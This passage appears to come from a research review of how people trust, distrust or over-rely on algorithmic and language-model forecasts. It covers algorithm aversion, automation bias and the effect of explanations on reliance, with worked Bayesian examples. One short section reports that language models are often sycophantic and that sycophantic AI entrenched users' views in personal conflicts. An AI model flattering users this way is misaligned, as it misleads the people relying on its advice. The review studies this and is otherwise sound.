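Later work by Dietvorst suggests a better explanation, that people compare the model with a target when they should compare it with the alternative. In one study that Chicago Booth describes, participants believed that an algorithm would do better than they would, but stuck with their own forecasts after learning that it usually missed their performance goal. The business-school task also had a five-percentile target. The model missed it about 82% of the time, which looks terrible by itself, but the participants missed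 it 86% of the time.

### Could the loss of trust be rational?

A false expectation can produce a large loss of trust through perfectly sound reasoning. Suppose an official is 90% sure that a forecaster is good and knows that poor forecasters err 40% of the time. The forecaster then makes one error. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

belief after the error = 0.9*g* / (0.9*g* + 0.1 × 0.4),

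where *g* is how often the official expects a good forecaster to err.

Suppose an official is 90% sure that a forecasting machine is good, and expects good machines to err 1% of the time and poor ones 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 such machines, 9 of the 900 good ones and 40 of the 100 poor ones would err. After seeing the machine err, the official is therefore only 18% sure that it is good, since 9 of the 49 machines that err are good. Now suppose the forecaster is a human, and the official expects good humans to err 20% of the time. Then 180 good forecasters and 40 poor ones would err, so the official's belief falls only to 82%. The official reasons correctly in both cases. If good machines in fact also err 20% of the time, the official's only mistake is expecting them to err 1% of the time.

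More experience does not necessarily correct a mistaken expectation about how often a good machine errs. If a good machine with a 20% error rate gets two of ten forecasts wrong, an official who expected that rate would end up 96% sure that the machine was good. An official who expected a 1% error rate would be only 24% sure, and after twenty forecasts with four errors would be 1% sure. More evidence of this kind makes the second official more confident of the wrong answer, because that official never considers that a good machine could have a 20% error rate. Real people are less rigid, as shown by the fall from 30 expected perfect ranks to about 15.

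Does this account fit what the participants did? In Study 1, they estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth.

| What participants had seen | Their estimate for the model | Their estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| neither forecaster | 47% | 37% |
| only their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| only the model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

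People who had seen only the model bet on themselves, which was consistent with their beliefs. They had learned that the model often missed, but not that they would miss even more often. Their mistake was to overestimate their own accuracy. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* likewise treats algorithm aversion and overconfidence as closely related, and relies on pay and repeated feedback to teach people how accurate their own forecasts are.

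The account works less well for people who had seen both forecasters. On average, they believed the model was more accurate, yet they were among those least likely to choose it. Whatever they expected of machines, it would not make sense to bet on the forecaster they thought was worse. The contradiction may be smaller for individuals, because these are group averages and participants gave their estimates after choosing. But the pattern fits Study 3b, where people bet against a model in which they had more confidence.

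Beliefs about a model's ability therefore don't seem to fully explain why people abandon it, though a general distaste for machines is unlikely to be the other reason. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) separates aversion based on beliefs about ability from a dislike of choosing an algorithm. Participants in that experiment who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour the human ones.

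### Would it help to see the model improve?

An error matters less if the forecaster will learn from it. Participants in the 2015 experiments thought humans were better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and that models were better at weighing information consistently. They had some reason to think so, since the model was a fixed formula.

*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model that visibly improves keeps people's trust. The 452 participants played a call-centre manager and estimated a day's call volume from six facts, such as the day of the week and recent sales. Some saw an adviser's estimates during eight practice rounds, while others first saw one in the ninth round, which counted towards their pay. The researchers described the adviser as either an industry expert or prediction software. For some participants the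 adviser's errors stayed around 5.5%, and for others they fell from 12% to about 4.5%. The researchers then measured weight on advice.

| Adviser | Weight on the human | Weight on the software |
|---|---|---|
| not seen before | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| seen to err at a steady rate | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| seen to err less and less | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing steady errors cut the weight people gave the software nearly in half, and seeing improvement restored most of it. Both differences were statistically significant. The gap between software and human after steady errors was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), and the initial preference for software could be due to chance. The improving adviser had a slightly worse average record than the steady one, so people were not just rewarding overall accuracy. But they may have been extrapolating, since an adviser whose errors have fallen for eight rounds will probably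 do well in the ninth. That inference doesn't require any theory about whether machines learn.

In a pilot test, people's own estimates were off by 5.5% on average, about the same as those of the software with steady errors. If the two sets of errors were independent, the best weight on that software's estimates was about 0.5. People who had never seen the software perform therefore gave it too much weight, and those who had seen it err gave it slightly too little. With the improving software, whose errors had fallen to about 4.5%, the best weight on the same assumption was about 0.6, and people gave it 0.64. Berger and colleagues present the drop in weight after steady errors as a problem to overcome, but it was mostly a correction towards the best weight.

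Language-model forecasters as a class have improved quickly, so an honest account of their record would include that trend. But an official who trusts a system because such systems are getting better may be counting on improvements that the version they use doesn't have.

### The appeal of a near-perfect answer

Another explanation, not specific to machines, is that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The gap between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than the gap between forecasts that are off by ten and twelve. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found this pattern in nine studies with 4,820 people, reported in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*.

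People favour erratic forecasters when each extra point of error bothers them less than the last. Suppose a model is always off by 9 points, while a human is exactly right half the time and off by 25 points the other half. The human's average error is 12.5 points, which is worse than the model's. But if a person's displeasure equals the square root of the error, the model causes a displeasure of 3 every time, while the human causes 0 or 5, an average of 2.5, so this person prefers the human. Squaring the errors, as the Brier score does, reverses the ranking, because the model's average is then 81 and the human's is 312.5.

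According to Chicago Booth, participants choosing between two models with the same average performance preferred the one more likely to make a near-perfect forecast, although it was also more likely to be far off. They would also pay more to upgrade to such a model when the expected earnings were the same. In other experiments, Dietvorst and Bharti varied how unpredictable the task was and offered an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. The less predictable the task, the more people chose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They thought their own forecasts were more likely to be exactly right.

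Whether this is a mistake depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do. A contest that rewards only the closest guess favours a forecaster who makes wild guesses. In most government decisions, though, large errors deserve extra weight because harm grows faster than the size of the error. A flood barrier two metres too low, for example, usually leads to far more than twice the damage of one a metre too low.

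The explanation also doesn't fit everything found in 2015, because participants in Study 3b thought the model more likely than themselves to be perfect, and many still bet against it. It is probably one cause among several, but it applies especially well to political questions, where uncertainty is high and a good probability forecast is never exactly right. If the true chance of a coup is 30%, an adviser who is certain there will be no coup is exactly right seven times out of ten, while a model that gives a 30% probability is never exactly right, even though it has the better Brier score (0.21 against 0.30).

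### Replications and repeated feedback

There is less direct evidence than the original paper's fame would suggest. *Replication report resources*, a guide for students planning their own replication, identifies only one published replication of Study 3b, by Jung and Seiter in 2021. It found an effect of around 14 points, about the same size as the original but smaller than the effect in Study 1. Berger and colleagues' results for advice-taking are in the same direction, and they cite Prahl and Van Swol's *Understanding algorithm aversion* (2017) as earlier evidence that people rely less on an algorithm after it errs. Prahl and Van Swol also found that people said they had much more in common with human advisers than with automated ones, although they had no relationship with either.

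Studies that follow people over many forecasts have more mixed results. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023), participants managed flood defences along a river. In each of ten rounds, they predicted the water level, saw a forecast labelled as coming from an algorithm or an expert, and could then revise their prediction. They lost money for every centimetre of error in either direction. The first forecast they saw was badly wrong, and following it cost them 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good.

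The researchers expected people to turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert after the bad start. They found no such difference, and over the following rounds people's use of the algorithm's advice rose relative to their use of the expert's. Across all rounds, people gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.40 and the expert's 0.31. With only 87 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result counts against the idea that one conspicuous failure is enough to make people lose trust in a model.

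Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, ran a much larger test. All 900 participants saw the same 24 records, each a run of eight successes and failures, and decided for each one whether to count on the next outcome being a success. One group believed the records were share-price predictions by AI models such as ChatGPT, another believed they were predictions by people, and a third believed they were rolls of dice.

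People held failures against human forecasters at least as much as against AI, which counts against the idea that they forgive humans more readily. When a record changed from mostly failures to mostly successes, the share of people willing to count on the next prediction rose by 61 percentage points for humans, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. The difference between humans and AI was significant in a regression but not in a simpler test.

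The second stage of the experiment looks more like the 2015 results. Participants learned how well they had judged the records, then chose an AI or a human as the source of one last record. Herold and colleagues found that good or bad feedback affected this choice about equally whether people had been watching AI or humans. But only 57% of those who had seen AI predictions chose the AI, compared with about 82% of those who had seen human predictions and 82% of those who had seen only dice. Half of the outcomes in the records were failures, so watching an AI be right half the time made many people less willing to choose it, while watching humans do equally badly had no visible effect.

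That comparison is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it seems, because most people initially favoured the AI, so the share choosing it had much more room to fall than to rise. People who have just seen one source do no better than chance may also reasonably want to try the other.

The two stages together suggest why studies have reached different results. People treat AI and human forecasters much alike when asked what a record implies about the next forecast, but they tend to abandon a machine they have seen err when asked which forecaster they want. Most studies that find strong aversion have used the second kind of question.

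### How long the loss lasts, and whether a known error rate prevents it

None of these experiments followed people beyond a single session, and in the 2015 studies participants chose whether to use the model minutes after seeing its errors. How long distrust lasts over months of ordinary work is therefore unknown. Within a session, trust can recover if good forecasts follow, as it did in the flood experiment.

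As a rough guide, the Bayesian example implies that an official who expects good machines to err 1% of the time needs eight correct forecasts in a row after one error to return to 90% confidence, while one who expects good humans to err 20% of the time needs three. Eight monthly inflation forecasts can be checked within eight months. Eight yearly forecasts of whether one country will have a coup take eight years to check, and few officials stay in a post that long.

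People who stop following a machine may also be slow to regain trust in it. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* reports on research by Professor de Véricourt, who argues that people may override machines because they learn badly when they look only at whether each prediction proved correct, even if they have no deep mistrust of machines. In that research, people's trust rose when they followed a machine's recommendation and it turned out right. Someone who has stopped following the machine will have fewer such experiences.

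Telling people the error rate in advance should help, since the Bayesian account blames a false expectation, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The flood experiment displayed the forecaster's average error over the previous 34 periods in every round, and participants did not especially penalize the algorithm for a bad forecast. But every participant saw that display, so the experiment can't show whether it made the difference. Dietvorst, however, found that people rejected an algorithm after learning that it usually missed their goal. An error rate by itself can even put people off if they don't know how bad the alternative is.

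It seems wiser to give the model's error rate next to the human one for the same questions. Many participants in the 2015 studies who saw both forecasters' results still chose the worse one, but they had to keep track of the errors in their heads over 10 or 15 rounds, which is harder than comparing two averages side by side. Giving people some control may also help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, found that people who could modify an algorithm's forecasts were more tolerant of its errors.

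For probability forecasts, an official also needs to know what counts as an error. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it happens. Such events should happen one time in twenty if the forecaster is good, and suppose they happen one time in five if the forecaster is poor. An official who was 90% sure that the forecaster was good should now be 69% sure. An official who took 5% to mean "this will not happen", and expected a good forecaster to be wrong about that only 1% of the time, would drop from 90% to 31%. Both officials are right to lower their trust, but the second lowers it far too much.

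## When do people prefer machine advice, or follow it too far?

People who have not yet seen a machine err often prefer its advice to a person's, a tendency called algorithm appreciation, though they may still give that advice too little weight. In other experiments, people followed machine advice that was wrong. People seem to rely on machines too little or too much partly because they respond only weakly to how good a particular machine is.

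### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and changed only its label. The experiments used the advice design, and most offered a chance of a prize for accuracy. In the first, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 earlier participants, and the man weighed 164. Taking an average is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the number to either an algorithm or people.

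| What participants estimated | Weight on advice labelled as human | Weight on advice labelled as an algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| a man's weight, from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| a song's place in next week's chart | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| how much a stranger would like a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| the man's weight again, with new participants | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The algorithm label added 0.12 to 0.16 in every case, and each difference was statistically significant. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a mailing list for the study of judgment, to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected the opposite result, with the human label adding 0.14.

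In another experiment, 301 online participants estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice was the average forecast from a public forecasting tournament. Participants again gave it more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, but US national-security professionals who answered the same questions heavily discounted the advice, whatever its label. The main analysis combines the three forecasts with the photograph task, so it doesn't isolate the label's effect on probability estimates.

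These studies usually labeled the human advice as coming from other participants, who had no special knowledge. The results therefore show that people preferred an unexplained algorithm to a group of amateurs, but not that they would prefer it to an expert.

### When the rival is one's own judgment

People's preference for machine advice shrinks when the alternative is their own judgment. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from the 2015 experiments and asked 403 people to choose which estimate would determine their bonus. Participants chose the statistical model's estimate 88% of the time when the alternative was another participant's, and 66% of the time when it was their own.

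Confidence ratings help to explain the drop. On a five-point scale, participants rated the model about the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72), but rated themselves above a fellow participant (2.86 against 2.53). Confidence in their own accuracy is probably not the only reason, because a third of those who could bet on themselves did so even though their group as a whole had much more confidence in the model.

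These results do not contradict the 2015 findings, because none of Logg's participants had seen the model's record. Logg and colleagues point out that later papers often cite the 2015 work as proof of a general aversion, a claim that does not appear in it.

Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, gave business practitioners two ready-made forecasts instead of having them weigh an algorithm's forecast against their own. One forecast came from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm, and the practitioners used both to prepare a forecast for their superior. The researchers found very little aversion, and argue that much of the aversion in earlier studies was attachment to a forecast that participants had worked to produce. Such attachment cannot explain the drop from 88% to 66%, however, because Logg's participants chose before they had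 made any estimate.

The practitioners did treat the two sources differently in one respect. They noticed and used a human forecaster's better record, but an algorithm had to outperform its rival by much more before they saw it as better. Some officials may therefore not come to trust a more accurate model even when they can see its results beside a human's, because they may not notice the difference.

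The wish to stay in charge may matter too. Irlenbusch cites work by Ivanova-Stenzel (2025) in which participants underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents demonstrably outperformed them. Someone who won't delegate to anybody is not averse to algorithms in particular, so a campaign to improve AI's reputation would do little to change their behaviour.

### Why studies disagree

Across the wider literature, people lean slightly against AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumer research, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a person responding to a human would be more favourable than a person responding to AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference. Responses were most negative towards robots, and more negative in transport and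 public safety than in business. The aversion has weakened over the years, and the most recent studies found almost none in judgments of AI's competence. *Not all AI is created equal* attributes much of the resistance to research methods, because more realistic studies found smaller effects.

An average this close to zero can hide strong preferences in both directions, and researchers have proposed several conditions that might explain which way people lean. The best supported is whether they have seen the machine make a mistake. Another is whether the task seems objective. Antoniou cites Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) as finding that people trust algorithms more when a task is measurable, like buying stocks, than when it depends on taste, like recommending jokes.

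Logg's results can be reconciled with this, even though the algorithm label helped almost as much in the dating task as in guessing a man's weight. Predicting how another person will rate a date has an answer that doesn't depend on one's own taste, unlike choosing a joke for oneself. Forecasts of public events also have answers that anyone can check, but people may not see them that way. This could be why Himmelstein and Budescu's participants said they preferred human advice on politics.

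Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) offer a related account in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, in which people's preference for AI or human advice depends on how capable they think the AI is and whether they want a decision tailored to them. A patient may want a doctor who considers their particular circumstances. An inflation forecast doesn't need to be personalised, so on this account a machine forecaster mainly has to seem capable.

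According to Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, Castelo and colleagues also suggested that Logg's participants were deciding for other people, while studies that found aversion had people decide for themselves. That fits the dating task fairly well, but not the airline task, where participants' own bonuses depended on the forecaster they chose and most still picked the model.

Another likely cause is how the human alternative is described, as Hou and Jung argued in 2021. People may prefer an algorithm to "another participant" but prefer "an experienced analyst" to the algorithm, without any change in what they think of algorithms. Research on advice in general makes this plausible. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 people, found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality,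 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Information suggesting the quality of the advice was the only factor that independently predicted how much weight people gave it. The 16-point gap between low and high quality is about as large as the effect of Logg's algorithm label. Perhaps people who knew nothing else about the source took "algorithm" mainly as a sign of quality.

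It also matters whether people must act on the advice. *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, a meta-analysis by Jin, Yang, Freling and Janakiraman in the *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing Special Issue*, separated studies in which people judged content as bystanders from studies in which they decided whether to follow a recommendation. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice. This preference was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* gives health plans as an example. People rate an AI's plan as highly as a human's, but are more willing to adopt the human's.

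Other studies of bystanders, including the one by Antoniou, are broadly consistent with this. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, knowing that AI had helped to create persuasive content did not lower readers' ratings of it. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read messages about policies such as drug importation. Labelling the author as an AI did not stop the messages from persuading them.

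The need to act cannot be the whole explanation, because Logg's participants had to use the advice and still favoured the algorithm. They may have done so because guessing a stranger's weight mattered little to them personally. In a government pilot project, praise from officials who read machine forecasts without having to act on them is poor evidence of what they will do when a forecast calls for an expensive decision.

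### Preferring a machine and over-relying on it

Algorithm appreciation is a preference for advice from a machine over advice from a person, while automation bias is a failure to heed evidence that the machine is wrong. Either can occur without the other. For example, a person who would follow a mistaken colleague as readily as a mistaken computer shows automation bias without preferring computers.

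In one of Logg's experiments, people preferred an algorithm's advice but still relied on it far too little. The 671 participants made a visual estimate and then received advice. Some were told the advice came from one person drawn at random from a group of 314, and others that it came from an algorithm using all 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34.

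The best weight on one equally accurate person is 0.5. For the average of 314 such people, the random part of the error has a variance only 1/314 as large, so the best weight is

1 / (1 + 1/314) = 314/315,

or practically 1. Errors that everyone shares do not change this, because they affect the participant's own estimate just as much. Participants therefore gave the single person 0.26 too little weight and the algorithm 0.66 too little. They preferred the better source, but not by nearly enough.

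Automation bias can be deadly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Human error also played a part in both accidents, and the operators' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

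Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on machines in a military task with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each. After their first answer, most received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing, and chose at random whether its recommendation was right.

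Participants switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. This figure includes many rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they had no reason to switch. If right and wrong recommendations were equally common, as the design implies, the adviser disagreed with participants half the time, however good they were at the task. If participants switched only after a disagreement, they switched in about 46% of disagreements.

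Switching that often may have been reasonable. During practice, with no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. They had good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training, and they were not told that its recommendations were random. The switching rate measures reliance and includes changes that corrected errors as well as changes that introduced them. Only switches from a right answer to a wrong one could be automation bias.

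The best-known result is that people with some background in AI are more likely to switch their answer after an AI recommendation than people with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. In their statistical model, the chance of switching is 20% at the bottom of the index, peaks at 25% and falls to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

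The fall in reliance at the top of the index is much less certain than the rise before it. The model's coefficients give 16% at an index score of 1, but no participant scored above 0.86. At 0.86 they give about 19%, close to the figure for people with no background. Few participants scored near that level; the average was 0.23, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions perfectly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a little familiarity with AI goes with more reliance on it, but it provides little evidence about experts.

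When people switched may matter more than how often they did. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a wrong answer, rather than replacing a right one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. For a person who is right half the time and switches indiscriminately, that share would be 50%. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people tell good recommendations from bad ones, though this result also depends on the small number of participants with a strong background.

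The description of the AI had little effect. Participants were less than two percentage points more likely to switch when the algorithm was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing. Those with below-average trust in AI largely ignored the description, unlike those with more trust. Making the task harder had about twice the effect, raising switching by 3.5 points. Relying on the AI more for harder tasks is sensible only if those tasks are not also harder for the AI.

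### Following bad advice from language models

Some experiments come closer to measuring automation bias because the advice is known to be poor. Irlenbusch reports that participants in prediction experiments by Chevrier and colleagues (2024) were more likely to follow deficient advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human, and earned less as a result. Chevrier and colleagues call this "algorithm credulity", and it is the opposite of the 2015 result. Also in 2024, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck found that people may follow AI advice even when it contradicts information in front of them.

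Telling people that advice comes from an AI does not reliably protect them from following bad advice. Leib and colleagues (2024) found that participants given AI advice encouraging dishonesty followed it to a similar extent whether or not they knew its source. Irlenbusch concludes that people learn from disclosure who produced the advice, but not whether it deserves to be followed. A ministry that labels a forecast "AI-generated" therefore does little to help readers judge it.

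Unlike regression formulas, language models are often sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with the user. In experiments that Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right in personal conflicts and less willing to repair the relationship. This over-reliance on the AI reinforced the users' existing opinions, so measuring how far people change their minds would not detect it.

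The finding is about quarrels, so applying it to forecasting takes some guesswork. Suppose an official tells a system that the chance of a coup is about 10%, and it gives a forecast of 20%, when it would have given 40% without seeing the official's estimate. If the official then moves to 15%, the weight on advice is 0.5, but measured against the 40% forecast it is only 0.17. The official may also mistake the near-agreement for independent support. Asking for the machine forecast before revealing one's own avoids the problem and has no drawback.

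Fluent writing may also lead people to trust a machine too much, but the evidence for this is weaker. Irlenbusch warns that the fluency of language models can hide errors, but cites no experiment that varied fluency alone. The closest evidence is about voice chatbots. Xu and colleagues (2026) found that drivers on a truck-sharing platform were 11% less likely to respond when a chatbot began by saying it was an AI, and that humanlike touches such as "um" made the drop smaller. Those touches changed how people responded without making the chatbot more reliable. A well-written explanation could similarly make people more willing to accept a forecast, even though the quality of the writing is a poor guide to whether the probability is right.

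### Where experimental economists stand

In a survey of work from 2020 to 2026, Irlenbusch concludes that people's reliance on algorithms depends on incentives, the information they have and who holds authority over the decision. He rejects both a general aversion to algorithms and a general preference for them. He treats the experiments as evidence about causes and conditions, and does not try to estimate a universal average effect of AI.

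Several studies in the survey suggest that people care more about results than about their source, but judge results badly. Germann and Merkle (2023) found that investors cared more about returns than about whether a human or an algorithm managed their money. But the investors had trouble telling skill from luck, which slowed their move to the better algorithm. Diecidue, Guecioueur and Xia (2026) found that people can underreact to changes in the probability that a machine's prediction is accurate.

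This insensitivity can lead the same person to rely too little on one system and too much on another. Suppose an official gives every machine forecast a weight of 0.4. If one system deserves 0.8 and another 0.1, the official underweights the first and overweights the second. Raising the official's general trust in AI would improve the use of the good system and worsen the use of the bad one. A better sense of which system is more reliable would help with both. The aircraft experiment and Kotzian's study suggest similar insensitivity, since participants in the first barely responded to how well tested the AI was and those in the second overlooked an algorithm's better record.

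People's reliance on algorithms also changes with circumstances unrelated to the algorithm's accuracy. Jung and Seiter (2021) found that time pressure reduced algorithm aversion because people became less confident in their own forecasts. In experiments by Greiner and colleagues (2026), people followed algorithmic advice more when their pay depended on performance than when it was fixed. Neither time pressure nor performance pay makes the algorithm more accurate, so the added reliance helps only if people were relying on it too little before.

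Even when each person relies on a machine sensibly, the group can become less accurate. Fügener and colleagues (2021) found that working with AI made individuals more accurate but their judgments more alike, which reduced the benefit of combining those judgments. If ten analysts all move towards the same machine forecast, their average contains that forecast's error, and their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is. Collecting the analysts' forecasts before showing them the machine's would preserve their independent information.

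Few of these conditions have been tested on the kind of forecast a language-model forecaster produces. The last column of the table shows whether the studies in each row used probabilities.

| Condition | Reliance on the machine | Evidence | Probability forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| people have seen the machine err | down | Dietvorst and colleagues; Berger and colleagues | no |
| the alternative is one's own judgment | down | Logg and colleagues | no |
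| people are good at the task themselves | down | Horowitz and Kahn | no |
| people must act on the advice | down | Jin and colleagues | many tasks pooled |
| the question is about politics, not economics | stated preference down, revisions unchanged | Himmelstein and Budescu | yes |
| the label says "algorithm" instead of "other people" | up | Logg and colleagues | yes, pooled with a photograph task |
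| people have a little familiarity with AI | up | Horowitz and Kahn | no |
| the machine is described as well tested | slightly up | Horowitz and Kahn | no |
| the task is harder | up | Horowitz and Kahn | no |
| people are short of time | up | Jung and Seiter | no |

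## Do stated reasons help people weigh a forecast correctly?

Language-model forecasters usually attach a page of reasons to each probability. In most experiments, reasons made people follow the machine more often, whether it was right or wrong. In principle, reasons should help people who respond too weakly to the quality of a machine's advice, by letting them follow the well-argued forecasts and reject the others. They work better for readers who know the subject or check the sources. Past accuracy is a better guide to which forecaster to believe.

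### More reliance or better-placed reliance

Stated reasons can make people more willing to follow any forecast, or they can help people tell good forecasts from bad ones. A finding that people "trusted the system more" could reflect either effect. To separate the two, experimenters use questions with known answers and a machine that is sometimes wrong. They show the machine's answers with and without reasons, and count how often people agree when it is right and when it is wrong. Ideally, reasons would raise agreement with the right answers and lower it with the wrong ones.

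Suppose the machine answers a share *p* of yes-or-no questions correctly. If reasons raise agreement with its right answers by *a* percentage points and with its wrong answers by *b* points, people's accuracy changes by

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*.

If reasons make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept a machine's forecast, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 8 points when the machine is right 90% of the time, stays the same when it is right half the time, and falls by 4 points when it is right 30% of the time. Reasons that only persuade can therefore help, but only if people are underusing an accurate machine.

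To test this with probability forecasts, researchers could give people a probability with or without its rationale and compare how much their Brier scores improve when they revise their own forecasts. Nobody seems to have published that test for language-model forecasts. Studies of interactive forecasting assistants come close, but they change several things at once. Most of the evidence therefore comes from factual questions and simple predictions.

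### Explanations before language models

Some of the interest in explanations came from research on algorithm aversion. In 2019 Yeomans and colleagues tested whether people or a recommender system could better predict which jokes someone would find funny. The system did better than strangers, friends and relatives, but people were reluctant to rely on it, partly because they felt they understood how a human would choose.

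People who understand a model may still use it badly, though. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who were shown how a simple model of property prices worked could predict its output better. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that in one part of that research, people's average error was $331,000 on their own and $232,000 with the model's help. The model's own error was $200,000, so they would have done better to copy it. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in almost all the earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help. The model was much more accurate than the people, so anything that moved people towards its answers improved their results.

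Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted phrases or a short argument. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time.

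Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, an explanation of the AI's choice improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, which may have made them more sceptical.

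The researchers also showed people the case for the AI's second-best answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with those recommendations less often, but their accuracy did not improve, presumably because they could not reliably find better answers.

In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

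### Reasons written by language models

Fluent arguments written by language models might be more useful than highlighted phrases. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people. Each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (about 48% do). A fictional AI system called Theta answered half of them correctly, and participants never learned which half.

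| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(People agreed so often with bare wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

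Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5, for a small net gain. Participants could hardly tell good explanations from bad ones, rating them 5.52 on a seven-point scale when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people less curious. About two thirds of those who saw no explanation wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who had read one.

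Links to sources raised agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open any. Those who opened links may already have been more careful. The links were also genuine and mostly accurate, which is not true of every system.

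Officials may still benefit from getting reasons as well as links with a forecast. If people reacted to a more accurate system in the same way, the figures in the table imply that adding an explanation to the links would improve accuracy once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues make the same point about systems that are much more accurate than their users. But the experiment shows that a reader's satisfaction with the reasons is very poor evidence that the answer is right.

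Longer reasons can make this worse. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a model's answer and estimated the chance that it was correct. Some saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", while others saw a short explanation or a long one, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations.

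However, longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants rated the right answer above the wrong one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare sentence, compared with 50% for guessing. The 3-point difference could easily be chance. The models' internal probabilities, which the researchers could read but participants could not, ranked the right answer higher about 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations did not convey it.

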